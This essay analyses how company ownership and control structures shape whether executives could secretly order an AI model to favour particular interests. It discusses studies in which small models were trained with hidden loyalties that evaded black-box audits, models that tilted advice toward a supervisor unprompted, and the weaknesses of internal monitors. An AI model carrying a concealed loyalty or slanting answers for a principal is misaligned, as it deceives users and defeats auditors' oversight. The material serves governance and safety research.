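# How ownership and control structures shape executives' ability to order covert model behavior

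## Covert model behavior and the basics of company control

A company that develops an AI model decides much of how that model answers. Initial training on a large amount of text gives the model its general abilities, and staff then use further training, called post-training, to shape how it answers and acts. After release, they can steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that staff can change without retraining. Users usually don't see the post-training or the system prompt, so the people who run the company could make a popular assistant secretly serve someone's interests.

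How easily executives could order covert model behavior depends in part on who owns the company and who can overrule its leaders. Among the big American developers, founders hold the decisive votes at Meta, Alphabet (which owns Google) and SpaceX (which owns xAI). Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, and a trust elects most of its directors. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI.

### What counts as covert

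*Covert model behavior* is behavior that a developer deliberately gives a model and does not disclose to users, auditors, or operators (the businesses that build products on the model). Covert behavior that advances the interests of a particular person or body is a *secret loyalty*. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines secret loyalty in nearly the same way and calls the beneficiary the "principal". Its examples of principals include an adversary state and an executive at an AI company.

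Suppose that former employees sue the company that makes an AI assistant, and a user asks the assistant whether the suit has merit. Every statement in the answer is true, but it opens with the company's defense, gives the employees' claims one sentence, and omits a recent ruling against the company. If someone at the company arranged that slant and told nobody outside, the assistant has a secret loyalty. The user cannot detect this loyalty from a single answer and has little reason to look for it, because the assistant is fair about every other lawsuit.

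The definition depends on intent as well as silence. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories and found that placing a model under a supervisor was enough to tilt its recommendations toward that supervisor's personal incentives, often while presenting them as objective business advice. Nobody had instructed the models to do this. The difference may not matter to a user harmed by such advice, but it matters for company control because no board or committee can block an order that nobody gave. A slanted answer alone is therefore weak evidence that someone ordered it.

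*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the Kwon paper by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes two ways the scope of secret loyalties varies: how widely the loyalty becomes active, and how much freedom the model has in choosing how to act on it. The lawsuit example is limited in both respects, since it involves one topic and one kind of slant. The broadest loyalty would let a model judge for itself, in any conversation, whether and how to help its principal. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have already trained some hidden loyalties into openly available models, though a laboratory demonstration is very different from an executive's order inside a large company.

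### Steering in the open

Developers also steer their models openly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. One rule bars models from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI. In the example given, a user who is short of money and wants only light help with coding and email asks about upgrading from the free plan. A compliant model tells the user that the free plan may be enough, rather than simply urging the upgrade.

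When a company publishes the rules for its model, outsiders can compare the model's behavior with them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as one of the reasons for publishing, since someone who gets an odd answer can check whether the company intended it or made a mistake. The same applies to a bias toward the owner. If the company in the lawsuit example had published a rule that its assistant would not discuss the company's litigation, users could have objected to the rule or taken their question elsewhere. Secret loyalties are designed to escape governance, market pressure and public scrutiny, but Kwon and colleagues argue that these may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer writes into a specification.

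Still, a specification is a company's account of its own intentions. OpenAI says the public version of its specification is fully consistent with the behavior it intends but may omit details, and it acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the specification. Anthropic's comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, allows a business that deploys Claude to restrict the model but not to turn it against users' basic interests. Anthropic adds that it may use some narrower guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them broadly, and that these should never conflict with the constitution. Unpublished details are therefore normal, and most are presumably routine, but an outsider cannot easily tell which ones are not.

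System prompts make the same difficulty worse. Under the Model Spec, only OpenAI can issue "system" level instructions, which outrank anything from developers or users, and both groups may be unaware that such a message exists. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other first-party products. This promise is valuable because a system message would be the easiest way to slant the lawsuit answer, but reading the specification does not show whether OpenAI keeps it.

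A commenter on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argued that an assurance that the public document is the full one is nearly useless unless the company also commits to keeping it so, because the company could start keeping the true version secret a year later without breaking a promise. OpenAI does announce revisions, as it did in August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes*, but an executive who wanted secrecy would leave the public document unchanged.

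### From shareholder to staff

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive directs the staff, including those who train models and write system prompts.

Even a shareholder with 90 percent of the votes has no right, as a shareholder, to tell an engineer what to train. Under section 141(a) of the *General Corporation Law* in the Delaware Code, which governs many large American companies, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Every other state has an equivalent, according to Open Casebook, a collection of free legal textbooks. Some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent, as the state's own guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains, but the board generally has the power and the duty to make business decisions.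 How a model answers questions about a lawsuit is a business decision. The shareholder with 90 percent of the votes can, however, replace directors until the board appoints a chief executive who will give the order, or can become chief executive and give it personally while still choosing the directors.

Votes and economic ownership need not match. Some companies issue high-vote shares, which carry more votes each than the shares sold to the public; a company with both kinds has dual-class shares. Take a company with 100 million shares. Its founder owns 10 million that carry ten votes each, and the public owns 90 million that carry one vote each. The founder casts 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53 percent, on a tenth of the economic stake. More generally, if a founder owns a fraction *e* of all shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder's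 portion of the votes is

*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*),

which passes one half as soon as *e* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). With ten-vote shares the threshold is one eleventh, or roughly 9 percent. A person or body with enough votes to decide who sits on the board is a *controlling holder*.

The gap between votes and ownership matters for covert orders because it can leave all the other shareholders unable to outvote the founder. It also means that if a hidden bias is discovered and the share price falls, other people bear nine tenths of the loss in this example. The second effect is easy to exaggerate, since a tenth of a very large company may be most of the founder's wealth.

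Section 141(a) lets a charter provide otherwise, which leaves room for other designs. A company can give a trust the right to elect some or all of its directors. The trustees exercise that right for a stated purpose and don't need a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works this way. A nonprofit parent chooses the company's directors much as a controlling shareholder would, but it has no shareholders of its own who could vote out its board.

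A public-benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. The rules for this balancing matter most in Anthropic's case. The form does not by itself reduce a founder's votes, so a public-benefit corporation can still have a controlling shareholder.

### Four questions about a covert order

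Whether an executive could give a covert order and have it carried through depends on the answers to four questions, which apply to any company whatever its legal form:

1. Who can remove the executive?
2. Who must know what the company is training?
3. Who can stop a training run or a release?
4. Who could refuse the order or report it?

Corporate law is clearest about the power to remove an executive. On paper, the board nearly always holds that power, so it is more useful to ask who elects the board and whether the executive controls those votes. Removal is also slow and happens after the order has been given. It deters a covert order only if the executive expects the board to find out.

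Section 141(a) makes the board responsible for the business, but the law does much less to ensure that the board knows what is happening in it. The section does not require a chief executive to report any particular training decision. Directors have a duty of oversight, which legally requires them to set up reporting systems and act on warning signs, but a system designed around safety tests or revenue may include no information about whom a model favors.

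The power to stop a run or a release tends to lie with a few senior people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists responsible scaling officers (executives in charge of a company's safety policy), chief scientists, chief executives, and safety and security committees among those who still make consequential go/no-go decisions. A chief executive could therefore both give a covert order and approve the release. A veto over releases also doesn't prevent someone from giving a new system prompt to a model that is already in use.

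An executive who cannot personally retrain a model needs staff who can, and each of them may refuse, raise objections with a colleague, or report the order to a director, a regulator or a journalist. The protection this gives users depends on how many people the work requires, how well each understands its purpose, and what happens to those who speak up.

The people who know about an order for covert model behavior may not be the people who can stop it. A board may have an undisputed right to dismiss the chief executive but never hear of the order. A safety committee may read the records of every training run and notice something odd, but have no authority beyond writing a memo. An engineer may know exactly what is going on but have only the power to resign. For anyone to stop the order, someone who knows about it must either have the power to act or be able to reach someone who does. Even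 a founder whom nobody can dismiss, however, may depend on staff who will not do the work.

The evidence is also uneven. A charter can establish who elects the directors, but it rarely shows who is told about a training run, and outsiders mostly rely on the company's own description for that. To establish what happened in a given case, they need internal records, testimony or tests of the model itself.

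### Why suspicion falls on leaders

People other than executives might also want a secretly loyal model. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists nation states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) among the possible sources of tampering. It says that insiders have legitimate access and know the systems, but that each is limited to one person's access and expertise. A chief executive can get around much of that limit by directing other employees to use their access and expertise.

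Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) argues that leaders of AI projects are the most likely source of secret loyalties. The paper is about the seizure of state power, a far graver matter than a slanted answer about a lawsuit, but its reasoning starts inside the company. Executives already have great power over their organizations, but building a hidden loyalty takes a lot of technical work, which would be very hard to do in a prominent model without anyone noticing. Once AI systems can do the research and development, a chief executive with exclusive access to them could have them do all the work of inserting the loyalty, with few or no employees left to see it. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to the models they build next. Outside auditors might miss it because their own AI tools are weaker than the company's or because the company gives them too little access to the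 model and its training data.

This argument describes a risk, not a known case. Forethought says the danger depends on AI much more capable than that of early 2025, and that detection methods will also improve. It also acknowledges that a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could insert a loyalty.

The premise about automation looks stronger now than it did then. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents write more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merges, and that people there review about 50 transcripts a week out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. They are worried about AI agents escaping control, and their figures do not measure anyone's ability to hide an order. The figures do suggest that fewer employees now see the work closely. But people still set the direction of research and make the consequential decisions at these companies,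 so Forethought's scenario of a leader working without human colleagues has not happened.

A 2026 post on LessWrong, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, reaches a similar conclusion about who is dangerous, but ranks state actors alongside company leaders. It argues that senior executives have direct access to training infrastructure, can get around security and monitoring, and will be among the last people AI replaces. The post is more hopeful about defense. An executive who used an automated researcher would have to instruct it in fairly plain language, so a company could watch for such messages. There are also few plausible principals, perhaps 25 of high priority, so auditors can test for loyalty to each by name. Both ideas are sensible, but the first is hard to reconcile with the claim that executives can get around monitoring. A log of the chief executive's instructions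 protects users only if someone the chief executive cannot overrule keeps and reads it.

Forethought sees the same weakness in its own proposals, which include audits for secret loyalties and security that holds even against senior executives. A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards before misusing a model. Government oversight is harder to remove because no executive can abolish it alone.

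## From an executive's order to a changed model: who must take part

An executive who wants the assistant in the lawsuit example to favor the company still has to get somebody to change the model. At a large developer, the change usually passes through several teams. Companies organize these teams differently and publish little about them, but the general sequence resembles that of other software development. Someone decides on a change, staff prepare it, other staff review and test it, senior people approve the release, and a team monitors how the model behaves in use.

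### The stages of an order

The decision may involve only the executive and one or two subordinates, such as the head of post-training. It can also leave the least documentation, because they can settle it in conversation. The subordinates can, however, compare the order with the company's published rules. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes two such rules. In its Model Spec, OpenAI includes "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the kinds of steering its assistant must avoid. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it does not want the model to "privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users". A subordinate at either company could therefore tell that slanting the lawsuit answer breaks a published rule.

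Someone then has to turn what the executive wants into material that a model can follow or learn from. A few sentences may be enough for a system prompt. Post-training needs example conversations or criteria for scoring the model's answers, and engineers, data specialists and outside contractors may all work on them. Many of these people see only a small part of the material, so a contractor who rates thirty answers about employment law may not know that the company wants the model's answers slanted. The dataset is a record of this work, and so are the files that show who added to it and which training run used it.

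In ordinary software work, a second engineer reviews a change before it takes effect, and the version history records who wrote it, who reviewed it and when. A colleague with no stake in the order is most likely to ask about its purpose during this review. But reviewers need time to ask, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. A reviewer with a long queue may not ask why a dataset contains so many conversations about one lawsuit.

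Evaluation staff test the model's abilities, look for dangerous knowledge and unwanted behavior, and file the results. They can miss a slant on a single topic if nobody has written a question about it. Such questions can be written. Finke and Casper, for example, found that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than other companies', though this finding alone doesn't establish that anyone ordered the slant.

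Senior executives, safety staff, lawyers and product managers take part in a release. They leave written approvals and, for major models, a public document describing the tests. Most of them know which version is being released and how it scored, but few have read the training data. After release, monitoring staff handle usage logs and complaints. By then the company no longer controls all the evidence, because users keep copies of the answers and can ask the model the same question again.

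### Changing a prompt and changing a model

A system-prompt change can skip much of this, since nobody has to book computing time or assemble a dataset. One person with the right access can write it, perhaps with a colleague's approval, and it can take effect within minutes. According to xAI, a single unauthorized edit in May 2025 changed how its assistant Grok answered on X. A company can slow such edits by requiring a second approval and testing each new prompt, but even then few people are involved.

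However, the evidence is easy to read because prompts are in plain language. Anyone who sees an instruction to favor the company in answers about the lawsuit knows what it is for. Version histories normally keep old prompts, and users sometimes get a model to reveal the current one.

Post-training takes longer, typically days or weeks, and uses computing time that someone must schedule and pay for. It also involves more of the people who prepare data, run the training and test the result. The changed model is much harder to interpret because it consists of billions of numbers, with no written statement of the purpose. The readable evidence is in the training data and the messages of the people who prepared it. Companies also make small training updates between major releases, and these may need far fewer people than a new model does.

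An executive therefore faces a trade-off. Using the prompt requires fewer accomplices than post-training, but it leaves a text that could embarrass the company on its own, whereas outsiders will struggle to interpret a post-trained model.

### What tests of secretly loyal models found

Experiments can partly show how much outsiders would struggle. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three openly available Qwen models to favor one politician. The models had 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. In new test conversations, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three sizes, and the models gave the same support to a different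 politician in at most 1 in 100 conversations.

The researchers then tested the models as outside auditors would, by conversing with them without examining their internal workings. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty found nothing with any of five standard techniques. Auditors who also knew what kind of situation triggered it still found nothing. Knowing the politician's identity helped a little. Direct questioning then worked in 17% of attempts on the 7-billion-parameter model, the best result for any technique on the three main models.

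False alarms were a problem too. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the trigger brought out the loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before the researchers trained it to be loyal. An outsider who published a few suspicious transcripts would have trouble proving anything without a clean model for comparison.

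Checking the training data worked better. In a dataset where one eighth of the conversations promoted the loyalty, an AI monitor read a sample of 100 and gave its highest rating of concern to seven, five of which promoted it. When the share fell to about 3%, the monitor gave that rating to three conversations and was right about one. These counts are tiny, but Lamerton and Roger argue that one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. They expect that a more sophisticated attacker could get past such a monitor. The check also requires access to the data, which the company's executives control.

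These results do not measure what would happen at a frontier company. All three models are small compared with leading systems. The loyalty was crude, encouraging violence and sabotage where an executive might want only a change of emphasis, and it appeared less reliably when the automated auditor led the conversation. Most tests used only 20 or 30 attempts. The researchers did not examine the models' internal workings, which a company's own staff can do and which might have revealed more. Those staff would also have more skill and better data than two researchers working on a public model, which could help people hide a loyalty as much as it helped others find it.

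The experiment does show that the technical core of the task doesn't need a large team when nobody else reviews the work.

### A simple model of secrecy

Suppose that *N* people must knowingly take part, and that each independently refuses or reports the order with probability *p*. The order stays secret and goes ahead only if everyone complies, which happens with probability

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each person independently has a 5% chance (*p*) of refusing or exposing the order, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, with three people and about 64% with 20. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for an order of this kind. The number of people, *N*, includes only those who understand what they are doing. A contractor who rates answers about employment law takes part in the work but doesn't add to *N* unless the pattern becomes obvious.

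This result depends largely on the assumption that participants act independently. In a company, one person may hire, pay and be able to dismiss all *N* participants, which changes the result in several ways. The table gives the chance of refusal or exposure under different assumptions, except in the last row, which gives the chance of exposure alone.

| Assumption | 3 people | 20 people |
|---|---:|---:|
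| Everyone independently refuses or reports with probability 5% | 14% | 64% |
| The executive picks people for whom the probability is 1% | 3% | 18% |
| Half of all possible teams have a probability of 0% per person, the other half 10% | 14% | 44% |
| One in five objectors reports, and the executive replaces the others | 3% | 19% |

The second row reflects hiring and pay. An executive who chooses the participants will choose people who seem unlikely to object, and may have promoted them for that reason.

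In the third row, the average probability is still 5%, but members of the same team tend to behave alike because they share a manager, a culture or a fear of dismissal. This hardly matters with three people, but with 20 it removes almost a third of the protection, because each extra person is likely to act as the others do. Whenever more than one person takes part, uncertainty about the whole team's attitude raises the chance of secrecy, even if the average stays the same.

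The last row separates refusal from reporting. Out of every 100 people approached, 95 comply, four decline and keep quiet, and one reports. If the executive can replace the four, their refusal only causes delay. The probability of filling each place before anyone reports is then 0.95/0.96, so the chance of exposure over 20 places is about 19%.

However, the order becomes harder to keep secret over time. The four who declined still know about it, and people change jobs, quarrel with their managers or develop regrets. If 20 people each have a 2% chance per year of talking, and they act independently, the chance that at least one talks within five years is about 87%. A covert order that applies for a single week before an election is therefore much easier to keep secret than a permanent loyalty in a company's main product.

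Ownership matters because it affects *p*. An engineer who thinks the board might dismiss the chief executive has a reason to report the order. If the chief executive also chooses the board, the engineer may expect that reporting it would get them fired and change nothing. Studies of subordinates under pressure give little reason to assume that most people would speak up anyway.

### When AI systems do the work

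AI that does research work could reduce *N* directly, which is the danger Forethought's report on coups describes. Tom Davidson, one of its authors, said in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, that AI systems replacing a head of state's human helpers would follow instructions "with far fewer qualms". In the company example, if AI systems did the work of 17 of the 20 people, the chance of refusal or exposure would fall from 64% to 14%, assuming the systems neither refused nor reported.

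Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as measured in August, up from less than 1% in February. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that an AI system "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates under closer human direction in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic says that Claude does not yet operate fully autonomously in any area it measured.

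The company also cautions that the index behind the number is a prototype based on Slack messages and other internal work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an AI evaluation organization, had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of this.

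Even if the figure is right, the index counts work rather than people, and a person still supervises every task that Claude leads, so the number of potential witnesses hasn't necessarily fallen by 26%. If a quarter of the people in the 20-person example were removed, 15 would remain and the chance of refusal or exposure would fall to about 54%. A supervisor may understand less of the detail than someone who did the task by hand. It would be more serious if one person could supervise what had been a whole team's work, but the published share doesn't show how often that happens.

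AI systems might also refuse. Askell and colleagues observe in Claude's constitution that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed many people's cooperation, and they want Claude to refuse to help with one even when Anthropic asks. This could restore some of the lost protection, at least for orders that the model recognizes as a power grab, but the lawsuit slant may look like routine editing. Unlike independent colleagues, copies of one model are also likely to respond to the same request in much the same way. If one of the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic runs at a time on its main internal platform agrees, most of the others probably will too.

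Automation does create more records. Raj reports that a monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions Anthropic analyzed in August. A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterward. An executive's request to an agent could therefore leave a fuller record than a conversation with an engineer. But Anthropic designed the monitors to catch agents that misbehave, and they may not flag an agent that is following a senior person's instruction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give outside evaluators access similar to that of the company's internal risk teams, which would let people whom the executive does not employ see the records.

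### Legal protection for refusing or reporting

For now, executives still need other people to carry out a covert order, and the law affects what those people risk by objecting. The law that applies to them most directly is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix it. The term includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

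The report must concern either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A loyalty that could lead a model to carry out a major cyberattack for its principal might meet this definition, but a slanted answer about a lawsuit falls far short of it.

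The second ground, a violation of the act, may be more useful. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its published safety framework. If a company's framework promised tests for secret loyalties and the company falsified them, a covered employee could report that. The engineer who prepared the data might not be a covered employee.

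SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, but they need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. A report could therefore reach the board without going through the chief executive who gave the order. That would help less if the chief executive were also the controlling holder.

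Older and more general laws may cover the lawsuit example better. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, either to a government agency or to someone at the company who has authority to investigate. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. No statute mentions secret loyalties, so the employee would need to identify some other violation. The obvious candidate is a violation of consumer-protection law. Federal and California law both prohibit deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promises an even-handed assistant while secretly slanting it may be deceiving its customers. That argument is plausible but untested, and an employee who relied on it would be risking their career. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law similarly protects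 employees who object to unlawful conduct, or to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Employees can also report hidden behavior under securities law if it makes a company's statements to investors materially false. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud internally or to federal authorities. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also bars companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the commission. A small bias in one kind of answer might not matter enough to investors to be material, but a hidden loyalty in the company's main product is a stronger case because customers could leave if they learned of it.

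In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects people who report within the company or to public authorities. Under some conditions it also protects people who go public, which the California provisions do not do. The AI Act prohibits certain manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when they materially distort people's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The lawsuit slant probably wouldn't meet that standard, but a loyalty designed to push users toward dangerous acts could.

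The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of the gap in the United States. As introduced, it would cover reports to regulators, Congress or a superior about violations of federal law involving AI, or about failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A hidden loyalty in a model the military used would fit that language much more easily than it fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

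Company policies can cover more than any of these statutes. An employee could use an internal channel to report that an order violates the company's model specification, even if it breaks no law. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. But a company interprets its own policy and can change it, and an internal channel is of little use if reports go to the person who gave the order.

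### Equity and exit agreements

Even employees with legal protection can have a financial reason to obey. AI companies pay much of their employees' compensation in equity that vests, or becomes theirs to keep, over several years. An engineer with a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years gives up $1.5 million by resigning after one year rather than carrying out an order. An employee whom the company unlawfully dismisses may eventually recover losses in court, but one who quits on principle usually has a weaker claim.

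Ownership still matters after employees' equity has vested. Employees of a listed company such as Meta or Alphabet can normally sell vested shares on the market and leave with the money. Employees of a private company often depend on sales that the company organizes, so its leaders may still have leverage over people who left years ago.

OpenAI's exit agreements showed how strong that hold could be. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to agree never to criticize the company or risk losing their vested equity. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the threat to vested equity and released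 former employees from the non-disparagement terms, except where the obligation was mutual.

A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, put concealed non-disparagement and non-disclosure clauses in severance agreements, and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI. SB 53 now forbids contracts that would prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects. The ban doesn't cover contracts that restrict criticism in the press or reports by other staff.

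Some people speak out despite what they stand to lose. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. According to NDTV, he left before his equity had vested. He objected to the danger of the technology as a whole, which he could do without revealing a confidential instruction. To expose a covert order, an engineer would have to disclose the kind of internal detail that confidentiality agreements protect.

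## Founder control through high-vote shares

An engineer deciding whether to report a covert order will want to know whether anyone can overrule the person who gave it. At SpaceX and Meta, the chief executive holds most of the shareholder votes, so the directors who could overrule him depend on him for their seats. At Alphabet, two founders together hold most of the votes, but neither is chief executive.

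### How small a stake gives control

A founder who holds all the high-vote shares, with *k* votes each, needs just over 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity for a majority of the votes. That is about 9.1% at ten votes a share and 4.8% at 20.

Real companies depart from this simple case. Early investors and employees may also own high-vote shares, which raises the threshold. If they own a fraction *h* of the company in such shares, the founder needs a fraction *e* such that

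*e* > (1 + (*k* − 1)*h*)/(*k* + 1).

For example, if others hold 5% of the company in ten-vote shares, the founder needs 13.2% instead of 9.1%. High-vote shares usually turn into ordinary shares when their owner sells them, so *h* shrinks as early investors leave. A founder can therefore gain control by keeping his shares while others sell. Wang and Binnie, writing for Reuters, note that votes at Meta became more concentrated as early investors sold.

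A company can also issue shares with no votes. If these make up a fraction *n* of the equity and the founder holds all the high-vote shares, the threshold falls to (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1). Nearly half of Alphabet's shares have no vote, which lowers its threshold to about 5%.

### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Press reports since then have put Elon Musk's voting power at 82% to 85%. The reports cover nearly the same shares but count them differently.

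SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of its investor prospectus, lists Musk with 849 million Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 5.57 billion Class B shares, which carry ten. The Class B figure includes 350 million shares under an option he had not exercised.

| What the calculation includes | Musk's portion of the votes |
|---|---:|
| Shares before the public offering, with his options | 85.1% |
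| Shares after the offering, with his options | 84.4% |
| Shares after the offering, without his options | 82.4% |
| The same, plus extra shares sold to the underwriters | 82.3% |
| The same, without shares he has not yet earned | 77.9% |

SpaceX reported the first two figures, and the others are calculated from its share counts. The prospectus gives two slightly different counts of the shares outstanding after the offering. The lower three rows use the count in the prospectus's description of the stock; using the count in the ownership table would raise the third row to 83.5%. The fourth row adds the 83 million shares that the underwriters, the banks that managed the sale, had an option to buy. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirms that they bought all of them.

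In August, The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026) reported that Musk owned 48.4% of the company on June 30 and had held more than 82% of the votes since the offering. The report's figure of 6.42 billion shares matches the prospectus total for his Class A shares, Class B shares and options, which make up 47.5% of all shares and options. The reported 48.4% is probably higher because disclosure rules treat a person's own Class B shares as converted to Class A and leave other people's Class B shares out of the total. Without the options, Musk owns about 46% of the issued shares.

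The last row of the table leaves out 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares. Musk earns these only if SpaceX meets targets that include colonizing Mars, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, but he can already vote them.

Musk could also sell most of his stake and stay in control. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares, or 3.6% of the company. With *h* at 3.6%, the formula gives about 12% of the company as the stake he needs for a majority of all votes. He needs even less to choose most of the board, because SpaceX's charter lets Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B shares exist. He therefore only has to own more Class B shares than the other holders combined, which also takes about 3.6% of the company. His restricted shares alone exceed that, so as long as he kept them, he could sell every share he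 has earned and still pick most of the directors.

SpaceX can also raise money without reducing Musk's voting power. The charter authorizes 10 billion non-voting Class C shares, none of which were outstanding after the offering, and permits new Class B shares only for Musk, his family and certain related entities.

### Removing Musk, or informing the board

SpaceX says that Musk can be removed as a director, chief executive or chairman only by a majority of the Class B votes. He holds more than nine tenths of them. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from fund overseers saying that he can be fired only if he votes against himself.

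Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie that this provision is not common. Controlling shareholders normally leave the dismissal of a chief executive to the board and rely on their power to replace the directors. The founder wins either way, but the usual arrangement lets the board act first. Directors who found proof of a covert order could dismiss the chief executive that day. To return, the founder would have to replace the directors and get himself reappointed, with the reason for his dismissal already in the news. SpaceX's directors cannot force Musk to do that. The provision does not mention his third title, chief technical officer, which is arguably the closest to model training, but he would keep all his authority as chief executive if the board took that title away.

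Musk could also quickly remove directors who pressed the matter. He holds a majority of the relevant votes for every seat, and the charter lets holders of that majority remove a director by signing a written consent, with or without cause and without a meeting or prior notice.

The board's membership gives some idea of who might object. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company will use the exemptions stock exchanges allow for controlled companies, which are listed companies with a controlling holder. Under these exemptions, it does not need a majority of independent directors or independent compensation and nominating committees. Securities rules still require an independent audit committee, and Reuters' *Space Exploration Technologies* (2026) reports that Roelof Botha joined the board in June as an independent director and a member of that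 committee.

Other directors have closer ties to Musk's businesses. Ira Ehrenpreis also sits on Tesla's board. Antonio Gracias sits on the boards of Neuralink and The Boring Company, two other Musk companies, and his investment firm leases computing equipment to xAI under three agreements worth about $20 billion over their lives. A director who challenged Musk might therefore be risking much more than a board seat, though these ties don't show that either man would tolerate a covert order.

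The audit committee is supposed to review transactions of more than $120,000 between SpaceX and its insiders or their affiliates. If Tesla bought advertising on X at a special price, the committee might see the contract. But if Musk had Grok describe Tesla's cars more favorably, there would be no invoice and no obvious amount to compare with the threshold. The order might be worth far more than $120,000 to Tesla without anyone treating it as a transaction.

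Musk is therefore the only person who can approve his own removal, and he chairs the board that would need to hear of an order for covert model behavior. As chief executive, he also has authority over the staff who could stop a training run or a release. The charter gives Class B holders a veto over certain mergers and over changes to their own rights, but it gives public shareholders no separate vote on anything the company builds. These terms establish only what Musk could do, so evidence of what he has done must come from Grok's behavior and the people who worked on it.

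Employees could still refuse such an order. Since the public offering, SpaceX's staff have had the Sarbanes-Oxley protections for employees of listed companies. Because SpaceX sells Grok to government customers, federal law also protects employees who report abuses of authority or violations of law connected with a government contract. An engineer who found a hidden loyalty in a model that an agency used could report it to that agency's inspector general, whom Musk can't dismiss. According to the prospectus, the government can audit costs, end contracts at its convenience and declare SpaceX ineligible for new ones. Those powers are probably a stronger outside check than any that public shareholders have, but they depend on an administration that wants to use them.

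### What shareholders can do in Texas

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes sue him through a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, typically against directors or executives accused of harming it. Even if the suit fails, it can uncover a covert order, because the court may require the company to produce internal messages.

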